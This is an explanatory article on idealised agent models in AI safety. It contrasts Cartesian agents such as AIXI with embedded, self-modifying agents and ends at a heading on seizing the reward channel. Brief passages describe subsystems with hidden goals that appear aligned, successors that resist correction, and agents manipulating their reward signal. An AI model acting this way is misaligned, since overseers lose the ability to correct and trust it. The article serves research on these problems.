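# Idealised agent models in AI safety: fixed-physics agents versus self-modifying agents

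## The two kinds of agent model and the question between them

An idealised agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that leaves out limits or complications a real one would have. AI safety researchers use such models because they want conclusions that do not depend on how any particular system works inside. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) explain in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that researchers can only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks), and that even a full blueprint might leave its behaviour hard to predict. Researchers can at least prove results about a model with few parts.

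The models fall into two families. A fixed-physics agent decides by a rule that nothing in the world can change, including the agent's own actions. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so events in that world can damage it or change how it decides. An embedded agent is also self-modifying if its own actions can change its later decision rule, its goals or its hardware. Most of the established theory concerns fixed-physics agents, although every machine built so far is an embedded agent.

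### The agent-environment loop

Both kinds of model start with an agent that acts and an environment that responds. The modeller partly chooses what counts as an agent. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, explains that a modeller may want to treat a drug-sniffing dog as having goals, but for other purposes may treat a dog as part of the environment.

The notation below is slightly simplified from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). At each time step $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all actions and percepts before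 step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each possible history to the next action, so $a_t = \pi(h_t)$.

A policy takes the whole history as its input, so an agent can learn without changing its policy. A chess program that switches to a new opening after a hundred losses may have followed the same policy all along, if that policy already included the switch. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count ordinary learning algorithms as self-modifying.

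The agent also has a belief $\rho$, which gives the probability $\rho(e_t \mid h_t a_t)$ of each percept given the history and the action just taken. Its utility function $u$ assigns each history a score between 0 and 1. A reward-maximising agent is the special case in which utility equals the latest reward, $u(h_{t+1}) = r_t$. A general utility function lets a designer make utility depend on the agent's actions as well, which can stop the agent from manipulating its reward signal instead of doing the intended task.

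A history may never end, so the theory gives later utility less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total utility of a history is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, u(h_{t+1}),$$

which cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. (For $\gamma = 0.9$ the ceiling is 10.) The agent does not know which history it will get, so it works with the expected value, the average over possible histories weighted by their probabilities. Two functions keep track of this. $Q^\pi(h_t a_t)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a_t$ now and following policy $\pi$ from then on, and $V^\pi(h_t)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ straight away:

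$$Q^\pi(h_t a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h_{t+1}) + \gamma V^\pi(h_{t+1})\,\big], \qquad V^\pi(h_t) = Q^\pi\big(h_t\,\pi(h_t)\big).$$

Write $Q^*$ for the highest value of $Q^\pi$ that any policy can reach. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the largest $Q^*$.

Suppose a trading program owns one share and has two actions, *sell* and *hold*. If it sells at step 1, it receives a reward of 0.5 and nothing afterwards. If it holds, it receives 0 at step 1. Selling at step 2 then brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

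$$Q^*(\textit{sell}) = 0.5, \qquad Q^*(\textit{hold}) = 0 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0) = 0.72,$$

and the program holds. A less patient program with $\gamma = 0.5$ values holding at only 0.4 and sells at once. The two programs agree about the market and about what is worth having. They differ only in how much they care about the next step, and the choice flips at $\gamma = 0.625$.

### Two ways to idealise

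Writers on AI safety often call an idealised agent "unbounded", a word that covers two departures from reality. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum (a website for technical AI safety work), distinguishes them.

One idealisation is unlimited computing power. The article's central example is chess. Claude Shannon, in the first paper on computer chess (1950), described a program that plays perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves to the end. The tree is finite, because a game is a draw once enough moves go by with no capture and no pawn move, but no physical computer could search all of it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Still, Shannon could state a procedure that would solve the problem in principle, which Edgar Allan Poe could not do in 1836, when he argued that no arrangement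 of wheels and gears could ever play chess.

The other departure is a simplified setting, which the article calls "unrealism". The world may be very small, or the agent may know its rules completely, or it may politely wait for the agent to move. A noughts-and-crosses program shows how far this can come apart from computing power. It would run on a wristwatch, but its world has nine squares and an opponent who takes turns. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, needs more computation than any computer could supply, and yet it begins in ignorance of which environment it faces. (Its environment does wait for it to move, so AIXI's setting is not fully realistic either.)

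A fixed-physics agent's immunity to alteration is a simplifying assumption, separate from any assumption about its computing power. A robot with more computing power could still be damaged by a falling rock, and a weak processor does not by itself expose an agent to alteration. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, found that earlier theorists had dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power but still placed the agent's computation outside the environment. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", for instance, accounted for the constraints of real computer architectures, but it kept this separation, as did the rest of the work they surveyed. A theorem about AIXI can therefore fail to carry over to a real machine for two unrelated reasons. The machine may be unable to do the required computation, or something in its environment may change the part of the machine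 that does the computing.

### The Cartesian boundary

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the separation between agent and world with the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing that happens in it, including his character's death, changes how his brain works.

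This separation is usually called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances. Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (2016) defines it as letting only sensory information into the agent and only motor outputs out. An agent would violate this boundary by eating a psychedelic mushroom that alters its computations, rather than just its sensory input, or by dropping an anvil on its own head. Neither can happen in a Cartesian universe, where nothing can kill the agent or modify its processing. Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent* (2016) explains that the standard formalism uses two Turing machines (abstract computers), one for the agent and one for the environment, each receiving the other's output. A human, by contrast, is made of atoms like everything else in the environment.

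Demski and Garrabrant call their human-like case Emmy, and put her inside the environment she is trying to improve. They list four ways in which she differs from Alexei:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and then has to worry about whether the improved version will keep her goals.
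- She consists of parts, of the same stuff as everything around her, and the parts may work against each other.

These are connected; for example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open problem to say what it means for Emmy to choose the best action. Alexei compares the outcomes of different button presses, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about, and only one action ever occurs.

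The boundary also shows up in the value formula. $Q^\pi$ uses $V^\pi$ for everything after the current step, which is correct only if the agent keeps following $\pi$. In the trading example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose that if the program holds overnight, there is a probability $q$ that a fault will rewrite it into a program that never sells. Holding is then worth $0.72(1-q)$, and selling at once is better when $q$ is greater than about 0.31. The standard calculation gives 0.72 for any $q$ because it leaves out the possibility of a rewrite.

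A modeller who knows $q$ can patch the calculation, for example by pretending that the market sometimes stops taking orders. This gives the right number here, but leaves open how an agent would work out $q$ for itself, across all the ways its actions might affect its own machinery. *Unbounded analysis* warns about this kind of patch, where a theorist adds a term for the expected utility of everything that changes the agent's processing or destroys its hardware, but never specifies how to compute that term.

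"Fixed-physics agent" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The usual terms in the literature are "Cartesian" (Yudkowsky), "dualistic" (Demski and Garrabrant) and "non-self-modifying"; Everitt and colleagues speak of the standard model. These terms don't mean exactly the same thing. "Non-self-modifying" describes only what the agent can do to itself, and somebody else could still drop an anvil on an agent that cannot edit its own code. A recent use of "Cartesian" has little to do with immunity. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies "Cartesian agency" to systems that connect a large language model, trained first to predict text, to engineered software that gives it tools and orchestrates its work. The boundary in that usage is between the model and the software around it.

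### The question

Should safety theory begin with agents that nothing can alter, and must we understand them before we understand agents that rewrite themselves?

According to *Unbounded analysis*, theorists can write down a simple program that ought to behave superintelligently if they assume that the agent has unlimited computing power but the environment does not, that the agent does not have to modify itself, that only sensory information and motor outputs cross the barrier between agent and environment, and that the goal is to maximise a sensory reward signal. If the barrier is permeable, so that the agent can take drugs or drop the anvil, nobody has such a program, even with unlimited computing power. One can read this contrast as a reason to build outward from the case theorists understand, or as a sign that this case omits the part that matters.

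*Unbounded analysis* gives the basic argument for starting with the simple case, which is that someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what the problem is, and should first work on pieces of it in idealised form. This argument is about computing power, and applying it to the Cartesian boundary takes a further step. The article also warns against simplifying too far. If a paper was very easy to write, its author may have simplified away the key issue.

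Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to think that the simple case removes the problem, since they trace Emmy's difficulties to her lack of the separation that Alexei has. They still credit AIXI with their sense that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want a theory that would let them understand Emmy in the same way.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that people can leave the problem of stable self-modification to later AI systems, which should be better at solving it than their designers. If he is right, the order of study matters much less, though those systems would have to be trustworthy before anyone has solved the problem.

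## What it means for an agent to be fixed or to modify itself

The phrase "fixed physics" is ambiguous. In the term "fixed-physics agent", it means that the agent's own decision rule never changes, whatever happens around it. But it can also mean that the laws of the agent's world never change. As far as anyone knows, that is true for every machine, including one that rewrites its code every second. When a program overwrites a line of itself, it changes the state of a memory chip, but the charges in the chip still move under the same laws.

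### A memory cell that changes

One example is an agent on a strip of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. A memory cell inside the agent holds "right" or "left", and at each step the agent moves one square in that direction. Arriving at square 3 sets the cell to "left". If the agent tries to move left from square 0, a wall keeps it there. The agent starts on square 0 with the cell at "right".

| Step | Square before | Cell before | Move | Square after | Cell after |
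|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | right | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | right | right | 2 | right |
| 3 | 2 | right | right | 3 | left |
| 4 | 3 | left | left | 2 | left |
| 5 | 2 | left | left | 1 | left |
| 6 | 1 | left | left | 0 | left |
| 7 | 0 | left | left (blocked) | 0 | left |

The law of this world is a fixed transition table that maps the current square and cell contents to the next ones. It has seven entries, because square 3 never occurs with "right", and the seven steps use each entry exactly once.

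The agent can also be described without the cell, using only its position and its move. At step 2 it stands on square 1 and moves right, but at step 6 it stands on square 1 again and moves left. The map from position to move has changed, and the agent caused this by walking to square 3, so on this description it modified itself.

But the standard formalism lets a policy depend on the whole history. The policy "move left if you have ever been on square 3, otherwise move right" produces every move in the table and never changes. Under this description, the cell only records whether the agent has reached square 3, and the agent has not modified itself.

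Self-modification can be more than a way of talking when something besides the agent changes the cell. Suppose a cosmic ray flips the cell to "left" after step 1, when the agent is on square 1. The agent turns back without having reached square 3, which the policy does not allow. No other policy fits either, because the history "square 0, then square 1" leads to a move right on runs without a ray and a move left on runs with one, and a function cannot return both. One can restore a fixed rule by treating the cell's contents as an observation, but then the cell belongs to the environment and the agent is only the rule "move in the direction stored in the cell".

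### Programs that rewrite themselves

"Do what the cell says" is a very small interpreter, a program that carries out instructions it finds in memory. The memory could instead hold a long list of instructions, some of which overwrite others. The interpreter would still carry out one instruction after another, and it would never change. Any self-rewriting program is therefore equivalent to a fixed interpreter working on changeable data. Ordinary computers work this way, with the processor as the interpreter.

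Computer scientists studied such equivalences early. *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972), a technical report from the University of British Columbia, starts from Ianov schemata, which are simple flowchart-like models of programs, and adds operations that modify the program. It gives an algorithm that converts a self-modifying schema into an ordinary one that does the same thing. The conversion has a limit, since certain programs that grow as they run are not equivalent to any Ianov schema. An interpreter with unlimited memory can still run them, because the growing text is just more data. (The equivalence concerns what a program computes. On some models of a computer, the fastest programs have to rewrite themselves.)

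The same move works for goals. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey for an agent with a pool $U$ of possible utility functions and a probability $P(u \mid h)$ for each of them given the history so far. The agent scores a history by the weighted average

$$u'(h) = \sum_{u \in U} P(u \mid h)\, u(h).$$

Suppose a household robot is unsure whether its owner cares about quiet or about tidiness. After a noisy morning of cleaning, it puts probability 0.9 on quiet, and the morning scores 0.2 for quiet and 1 for tidiness, so $u' = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.28$. $u'$ is a fixed function from histories to scores, even though the weights shift as the robot learns more and its goal seems to change. Hibbard concludes that without some specific mechanism behind $P(u \mid h)$, one may as well say that the agent has the single utility function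 $u'$.

An agent can always be described as following some fixed rule, so the useful question is where that rule is. In a fixed-physics agent, it is the decision rule, which is what theorems about the agent describe. In a machine whose whole program can change, it is the interpreter, which has no goals and would run any program equally well. Knowing that a processor faithfully executes whatever is in its memory is therefore not enough to predict whether the machine will pursue the same goal tomorrow. Physical damage, such as from a falling anvil, can change the processor too, leaving only the laws of physics fixed.

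Whether an agent can modify itself affects how much existing theory one can keep. Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, considers patching the standard model by letting some actions and observations modify the policy. He argues that if any aspect of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning stop working, along with older planning and control algorithms and the basic conclusions of the rational-actor model in economics. He doesn't prove this, and taken literally it seems too strong. A theorem about which policy is best remains mathematically true, but it can no longer be used to predict what the machine will do, because nothing ensures that the machine will keep following that policy.

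### Three tests

"Does it modify itself?" is thus too vague to settle much. It helps to write down a policy first, as a map from whole histories to actions, and then to ask three narrower questions:

- Can anything other than the agent alter this policy, so that the agent later responds to some history differently?
- Can the agent's own actions alter it?
- Does the agent's model of the world represent these possibilities?

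For AIXI, the standard example of a fixed-physics agent, the answer is no each time. Other cases are less clear and are easiest to consider one event at a time.

| Event | Does something else alter the policy? | Does the agent's own action alter it? | Does the agent's model represent the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program changes its opening after a hundred losses, as its code prescribes | No | No | There is no change to represent |
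| A falling rock injures a person's brain | Yes | No | Often (people wear helmets) |
| A person knowingly takes a psychedelic drug | No | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| A robot builds an exact copy of itself and carries on | No | No | There is no change, but the robot has to predict the copy |
| A robot builds an improved version, hands over its work and shuts down | No | Yes, if the new robot counts as the same agent | Depends on the design |

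The tests only work if the policy is specified before they are applied. Otherwise someone could say that the injured person had always been following the policy "speak normally until a rock hits you, and slur your words afterwards", and no event would ever count as altering anybody. For a machine, the natural choice is the policy its designers meant it to run. For a person, it is roughly how they would have responded without the injury.

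Whether learning changes the policy also depends on this choice. When a neural network is being trained, each update changes the policy if the policy is the network alone, but not if it includes the training algorithm. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a safety argument that relies on one may fail under the other. For example, test results describe the network only as it was when tested, whereas a proof about the training algorithm would still apply after later updates.

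An agent that builds a copy of itself does not change its own policy, but copying raises many of the same worries as self-modification. If the new agent has a mistake in its goals, it makes little practical difference whether the old agent built the new one or turned into it. The literature therefore often treats both cases under the heading of successors.

An agent's model and its designer's model can differ in whether they represent the change. Flint gives the example of a house whose builders used thermodynamics to choose its insulation, though nothing in the house computes the laws of thermodynamics. Similarly, an engineer may think of a robot vacuum as an agent with observations and actions, while the vacuum has no concept of itself as an agent. The worrying case is a machine that events can alter but whose model leaves this out. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent which doesn't recognise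 that its memory or computing device might be altered may tend towards very risky behaviour.

### An environment that computes its agent

Orseau and Ring formalise this possibility by removing the Cartesian boundary in stages. At each step, their first agent outputs an action and the policy it will use at the next step. Only its own outputs can change its policy. They then make the agent "space-embedded", meaning that its code and memory are inside the environment. The agent now only proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have, which may be different. Such an agent can in principle predict that its human engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI cannot predict this even in principle, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that optimises its own code.

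A space-embedded agent still has an unrealistic advantage, because a separate device with unlimited power runs its policy. In the last stage the environment does the computing as well, and Orseau and Ring call the result "space-time-embedded". Separate symbols for actions and observations are now unnecessary. What remains is a sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ in which $\pi_t$ stands for the agent's code and memory at time $t$. Writing $\pi_{<t}$ for everything before time $t$ and $\pi_{1:t}$ for everything up to and including it, the value of a sequence so far is

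$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

and the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1).$$

Here $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ next, $u$ scores the sequence, and the weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each time step counts. $\Pi$ is the set of possible agents, and $\Pi^l$ contains those that fit into $l$ bits. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. The limit represents the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, since the environment then determines the agent's size and how much computation it gets.

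In the usual value formula, the same $\pi$ governs every future step. Here the environment determines what the agent becomes, so damage, upgrades and self-editing all enter through $\rho$. The formula maximises only over the first program, $\pi_1$. Orseau and Ring point out that the real choice is made by whoever or whatever writes $\pi_1$, such as the programmers, who are also part of the environment.

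The agent on four squares fits this framework. Suppose the programmers set one bit, the initial contents of the memory cell, and the utility is 1 whenever the agent is on square 3 and 0 otherwise. If they choose "right", the agent visits square 3 once, at time 4 if it starts at time 1, for a value of $\gamma_4$; if they choose "left", it never leaves square 0 and the value is 0. So $\pi^*$ is "right", provided $\gamma_4 > 0$. The framework treats the later flip to "left" as another transition, so there is no need to decide whether it was self-modification. The utility function depends on the agent's position, which the framework allows because $\pi_t$ at later times can cover as much of the environment as one likes.

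Orseau and Ring's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and to achieve that it may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them. Every part of the agent can change, and it may drift away from its original cells or blur into the rest of the grid. Its utility function need not be written down anywhere inside it.

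Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-maximising agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, one can construct an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. This is possible because the environment can identify the agent by its code, not only by its actions.

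The formula is so general that, as Hibbard points out, it gives no way to compute $\rho$. AIXI specifies how to predict its environment from observations, but this framework assumes nothing about observations and so specifies no such method. Hibbard therefore doesn't consider it the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring write that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in. They also concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the interaction between agent and environment. Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns a model of itself from its past actions and the values that followed them, and uses that model to judge actions that would protect the agent or give it more computing power. He argues that this is not circular, because an agent with limited resources learns only approximate models of the world and of itself.

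An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions is part of what it is calculating. Orseau and Ring say their framework avoids this self-reference because it works out how well each possible agent would do and selects the best, whether or not that agent reasons about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in *New paper* (2014), which agrees that the framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-modifying agent may run into problems of self-reference when it treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In their formal-logic model, one naive approach lets the agent put off an important task forever. The two positions are compatible because Orseau and Ring rank agents from the outside, while Fallenstein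 and Soares study how the agent itself should reason. However, the ranking gives no method for finding the top-ranked agent, which anyone who wants to build it would need.

### What embedding involves besides modification

Self-modification is one of several things that make embedded agents hard to understand. Demski and Garrabrant describe a dualistic agent such as AIXI as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its environment, since AIXI is uncomputable and the environments it considers are computable. They describe four problem areas for embedded agents, which they regard as parts of a single problem.

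"Embedded Agency" discusses Emmy's difficulty with choosing under the heading of decision theory. Her action is a fact about the world, so an agent like her may be able to work out in advance what it will do. If it is certain it won't take some action, that action has probability zero, and calculating the expected utility given that action means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the trouble with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its small universe. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the 10, I get $y$ dollars". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$ it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. This looks safe, but with enough time the agent always takes the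 5:

1. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars".
2. Suppose $P$ has a proof. Then the agent finds it and takes the 5.
3. In that case $P$ is true. The agent does get 5 dollars for taking the 5, and the part about the 10 is true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
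5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system which can prove this can also prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", the theorem reads $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$.
6. So the agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes the 5.

The set-up is somewhat rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent needs to find a proof to take the 5 but not to take the 10. If the agent treats both actions alike, the result depends on the order in which it looks for proofs. Still, the agent's code never changes in this example, and the mistake comes entirely from the agent reasoning about itself as part of the world.

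Embedded world-models, another of the areas, is about an agent smaller than the world it has to model. Such an agent can't include the true world among its hypotheses, which undermines many guarantees about learning. It also has to handle uncertainty about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and to combine coarse and detailed models of the same thing. It may discover that the concepts used to state its goal don't match the world, which is called an ontological crisis.

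Robust delegation covers an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or becomes one. Each has all the power in one sense, the first agent because it decides what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant's open problems include reasoning about a successor whose exact actions one cannot predict (Vingean reflection), having the successor learn the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor, and getting the successor to allow corrections when it has an incentive to resist them (corrigibility).

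In subsystem alignment, the danger comes from the agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world might start a subprocess whose only goal is to make money, which might then propose profitable plans that destroy the world. An agent can also create a misaligned subsystem by accident. When it searches a rich enough space of possible solutions, it may find one that is itself an optimiser with a different goal and an incentive to appear aligned.

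Within embedded agency, only robust delegation is directly about self-modification. A complete theory of how agents should rewrite themselves would leave much of embedded agency unsolved. Some of the remaining problems, such as the five-and-ten problem, can be studied with agents whose code never changes.

### When the assumption of a fixed policy misleads

Flint asks what goes wrong when people or machines treat something changeable as if it had a fixed policy. He considers both humans and machines as the ones doing the looking, and lets each look at themselves, at others of their kind and at the other kind. This gives six cases, among which he distributes twelve pitfalls:

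- People looking at themselves may decide that an unchangeable part of them causes harm, and fight it instead of acting differently. Or they may put off their taxes because they expect to be just as willing later, when each delay in fact strengthens the habit of delaying.
- People looking at other people may hate someone who has caused harm, when that person could have changed if asked. Flint adds Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled two boxes according to what it expects a player to do. A player who thinks of their own decision procedure as fixed may assume that the predictor has already marked them down as someone who takes both boxes, and then take both.
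- Designers looking at machines may concentrate on the decision algorithm and neglect the sensors and hardware. They may ask what they would do in the machine's place when they could simply choose a design with the consequences they want. They may also assume that a powerful AI must have an unchanging decision algorithm, and so believe they must either solve every philosophical and technical problem before building one or release a system that may act against their wishes.
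- A machine that models itself as a fixed agent may blame the environment for errors in its own hardware, or overlook that an action would change its own decision algorithm.
- A machine looking at people may assume that their values are fixed, and misjudge children or adults whose lives are changing. It may also find it incomprehensible that an engineer is trying to modify it.
- A machine looking at other machines may choose conflict because it takes their behaviour to be beyond negotiation.

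Several of these mistakes do not follow from a fixed policy in the formal sense. A policy that takes the whole history as input can include "if you find that you have caused harm, act differently" and "if someone offers you good terms, accept them". Someone who concludes from one harmful act that they will always repeat it is imagining a cruder policy, like the map from position to move on the four squares. Flint's objections about hatred and conflict apply to that cruder picture, which people may well use in practice. His objections about hardware and repair are harder to answer, because a self-model that treats the policy as unalterable leaves out the effects of altering it, however much history the policy takes into account.

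Human values are an intermediate case. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a value function that explains a person's observed actions. Flint says that if this function could change at every step, the problem would be hopelessly underspecified, though he thinks a limit on its rate of change might help. Describing a growing child by a single value function over her whole history would keep the function fixed but make it impossible to learn. Far too many functions would fit the same observations, so the program would be no closer to predicting what she will want next year.

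In the comments, Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, used the designers' all-or-nothing handover as his example, and Flint approved the summary. The handover does not strictly follow from a fixed algorithm either, since a fixed algorithm could include accepting corrections from its operators. The problem of corrigibility is whether anyone can build a capable system that reliably accepts such corrections.

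Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, found it ironic that thinking of oneself or others as agents can reduce one's agency, as it does in self-hatred and procrastination. Flint agreed and suggested that thinking in terms of Cartesian agents causes "a lack of power", though he was unsure whether agency and power are the same thing. Worley imagined eventually doing without the agent model, or at least not holding it too tightly. Flint replied that the model is great to use when it helps, and that it is good to be able to set it aside. He goes further in his post. Although Demski and Garrabrant's work inspired it, he would rather look for a "post-agent model" than adapt the agent model to embedded systems. He doesn't say what such a model would contain, but suggests looking for ideas in research on how thinking depends on the body, including Rodney Brooks's work on robots that act intelligently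 without internal representations.

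## AIXI, the standard model of an agent that cannot be altered

AIXI combines two older theories, decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows how likely its environment is to respond in each way. Solomonoff's theory gives predictions for an agent that has to learn those probabilities from data. Hutter (2003) joined the two in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* to obtain an agent that can start in any computable environment without knowing which one it is in.

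### Building the agent

AIXI treats each possible environment as a binary program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. The program must output the percept for each step before it reads the next action, so later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. All the programs run on a universal machine $U$, a computer that can imitate any other computer if given the right program.

Each program starts with the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the probability of writing the program by tossing a coin for every bit, and each extra bit halves it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects the weights with Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. AIXI keeps all the hypotheses that fit but gives simpler ones more weight. Environments that involve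 chance need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them. For example, two equally long programs, one printing heads and the other tails, can represent a single coin toss.

AIXI learns by discarding any program whose output differs from what the agent has seen. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and percepts until its last step, $m$. Hutter fits the whole agent into one line:

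$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when $U$ runs them with the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m$. These include the percepts the agent has already received, so a program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing.
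- The square bracket is the total reward from the current step $t$ to the end.
- Each $\sum_{o r}$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then. They alternate because actions and percepts alternate.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best current action itself, where a $\max$ would return its value.

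The weights in the formula don't add up to 1, so they are not quite probabilities. Dividing them by the total weight of the surviving programs would make them probabilities, but it would scale every option equally and leave the choice of action unchanged.

One can also write AIXI with a single belief that combines all the environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this belief the universal mixture:

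$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment, which may involve chance, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that it responds to the first $t$ actions with the percepts $e_{1:t}$. The prior weight $w_\nu$ can be $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. Strictly, the sum runs over the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a slightly larger class than the computable environments. AIXI is an expected-utility maximiser with reward as its utility and $\xi$ as its belief.

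### An example with two surviving environments

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only three programs matter. The weights below are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Program | Length | Left pays | Right pays | Starting weight | Weight after left pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 bits | 0 | 0 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 10 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 4/13 | 0.8 |
| C | 12 bits | 0.5 | 1 | 1/13 | 0.2 |

AIXI presses left, receives 0.5 and discards A. Program B is two bits shorter than C, so it has four times the weight, and the posterior weights are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Pressing left again will never change these weights, because B and C make the same predictions about the left button.

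If only one step remains, pressing right is worth $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. Pressing left is worth 0.5, so AIXI presses left. With more time, it can use the right button as an experiment. It presses right once, stays with right if it receives 1, and otherwise returns to left. Over $n$ remaining steps, this plan is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.5\,(n-1) + 0.2 \times n = 0.6n - 0.4,$$

against $0.5n$ for always pressing left. The experiment is worth making when $n$ is greater than 4. With ten steps left, it brings 5.6 instead of 5.

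The formula contains no bonus for curiosity, so AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that an agent can explore too much as well as too little.

### What the model holds fixed

AIXI's policy never changes, since nothing in the environment overwrites it (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). AIXI's formula relies on this because every later $\max$ represents a choice by the same agent, with the same goal and unlimited foresight.

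AIXI receives reward from the environment as part of its percept, and it counts any number that arrives through this reward channel as reward, however the number was produced. No action can make the agent pursue something else. But the process that produces the number is part of the environment, so the agent's actions may be able to affect it.

AIXI also has unlimited computing power, while its environments do not. Hutter describes it as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody could generally tell whether the guesses had settled. Wyeth and Hutter say that the exact version may be even harder to compute. Since AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, none of those environments can contain a complete AIXI.

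Researchers have relaxed the assumption about computing power. Hutter's 2003 variant AIXI*tl* considers only programs below a set length and running time, but it is still far too slow to use. A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the sum over all programs with a method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of searching them all. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These versions have limited computing time, but their programmers still model them as agents outside the game.

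### Seizing the reward channel

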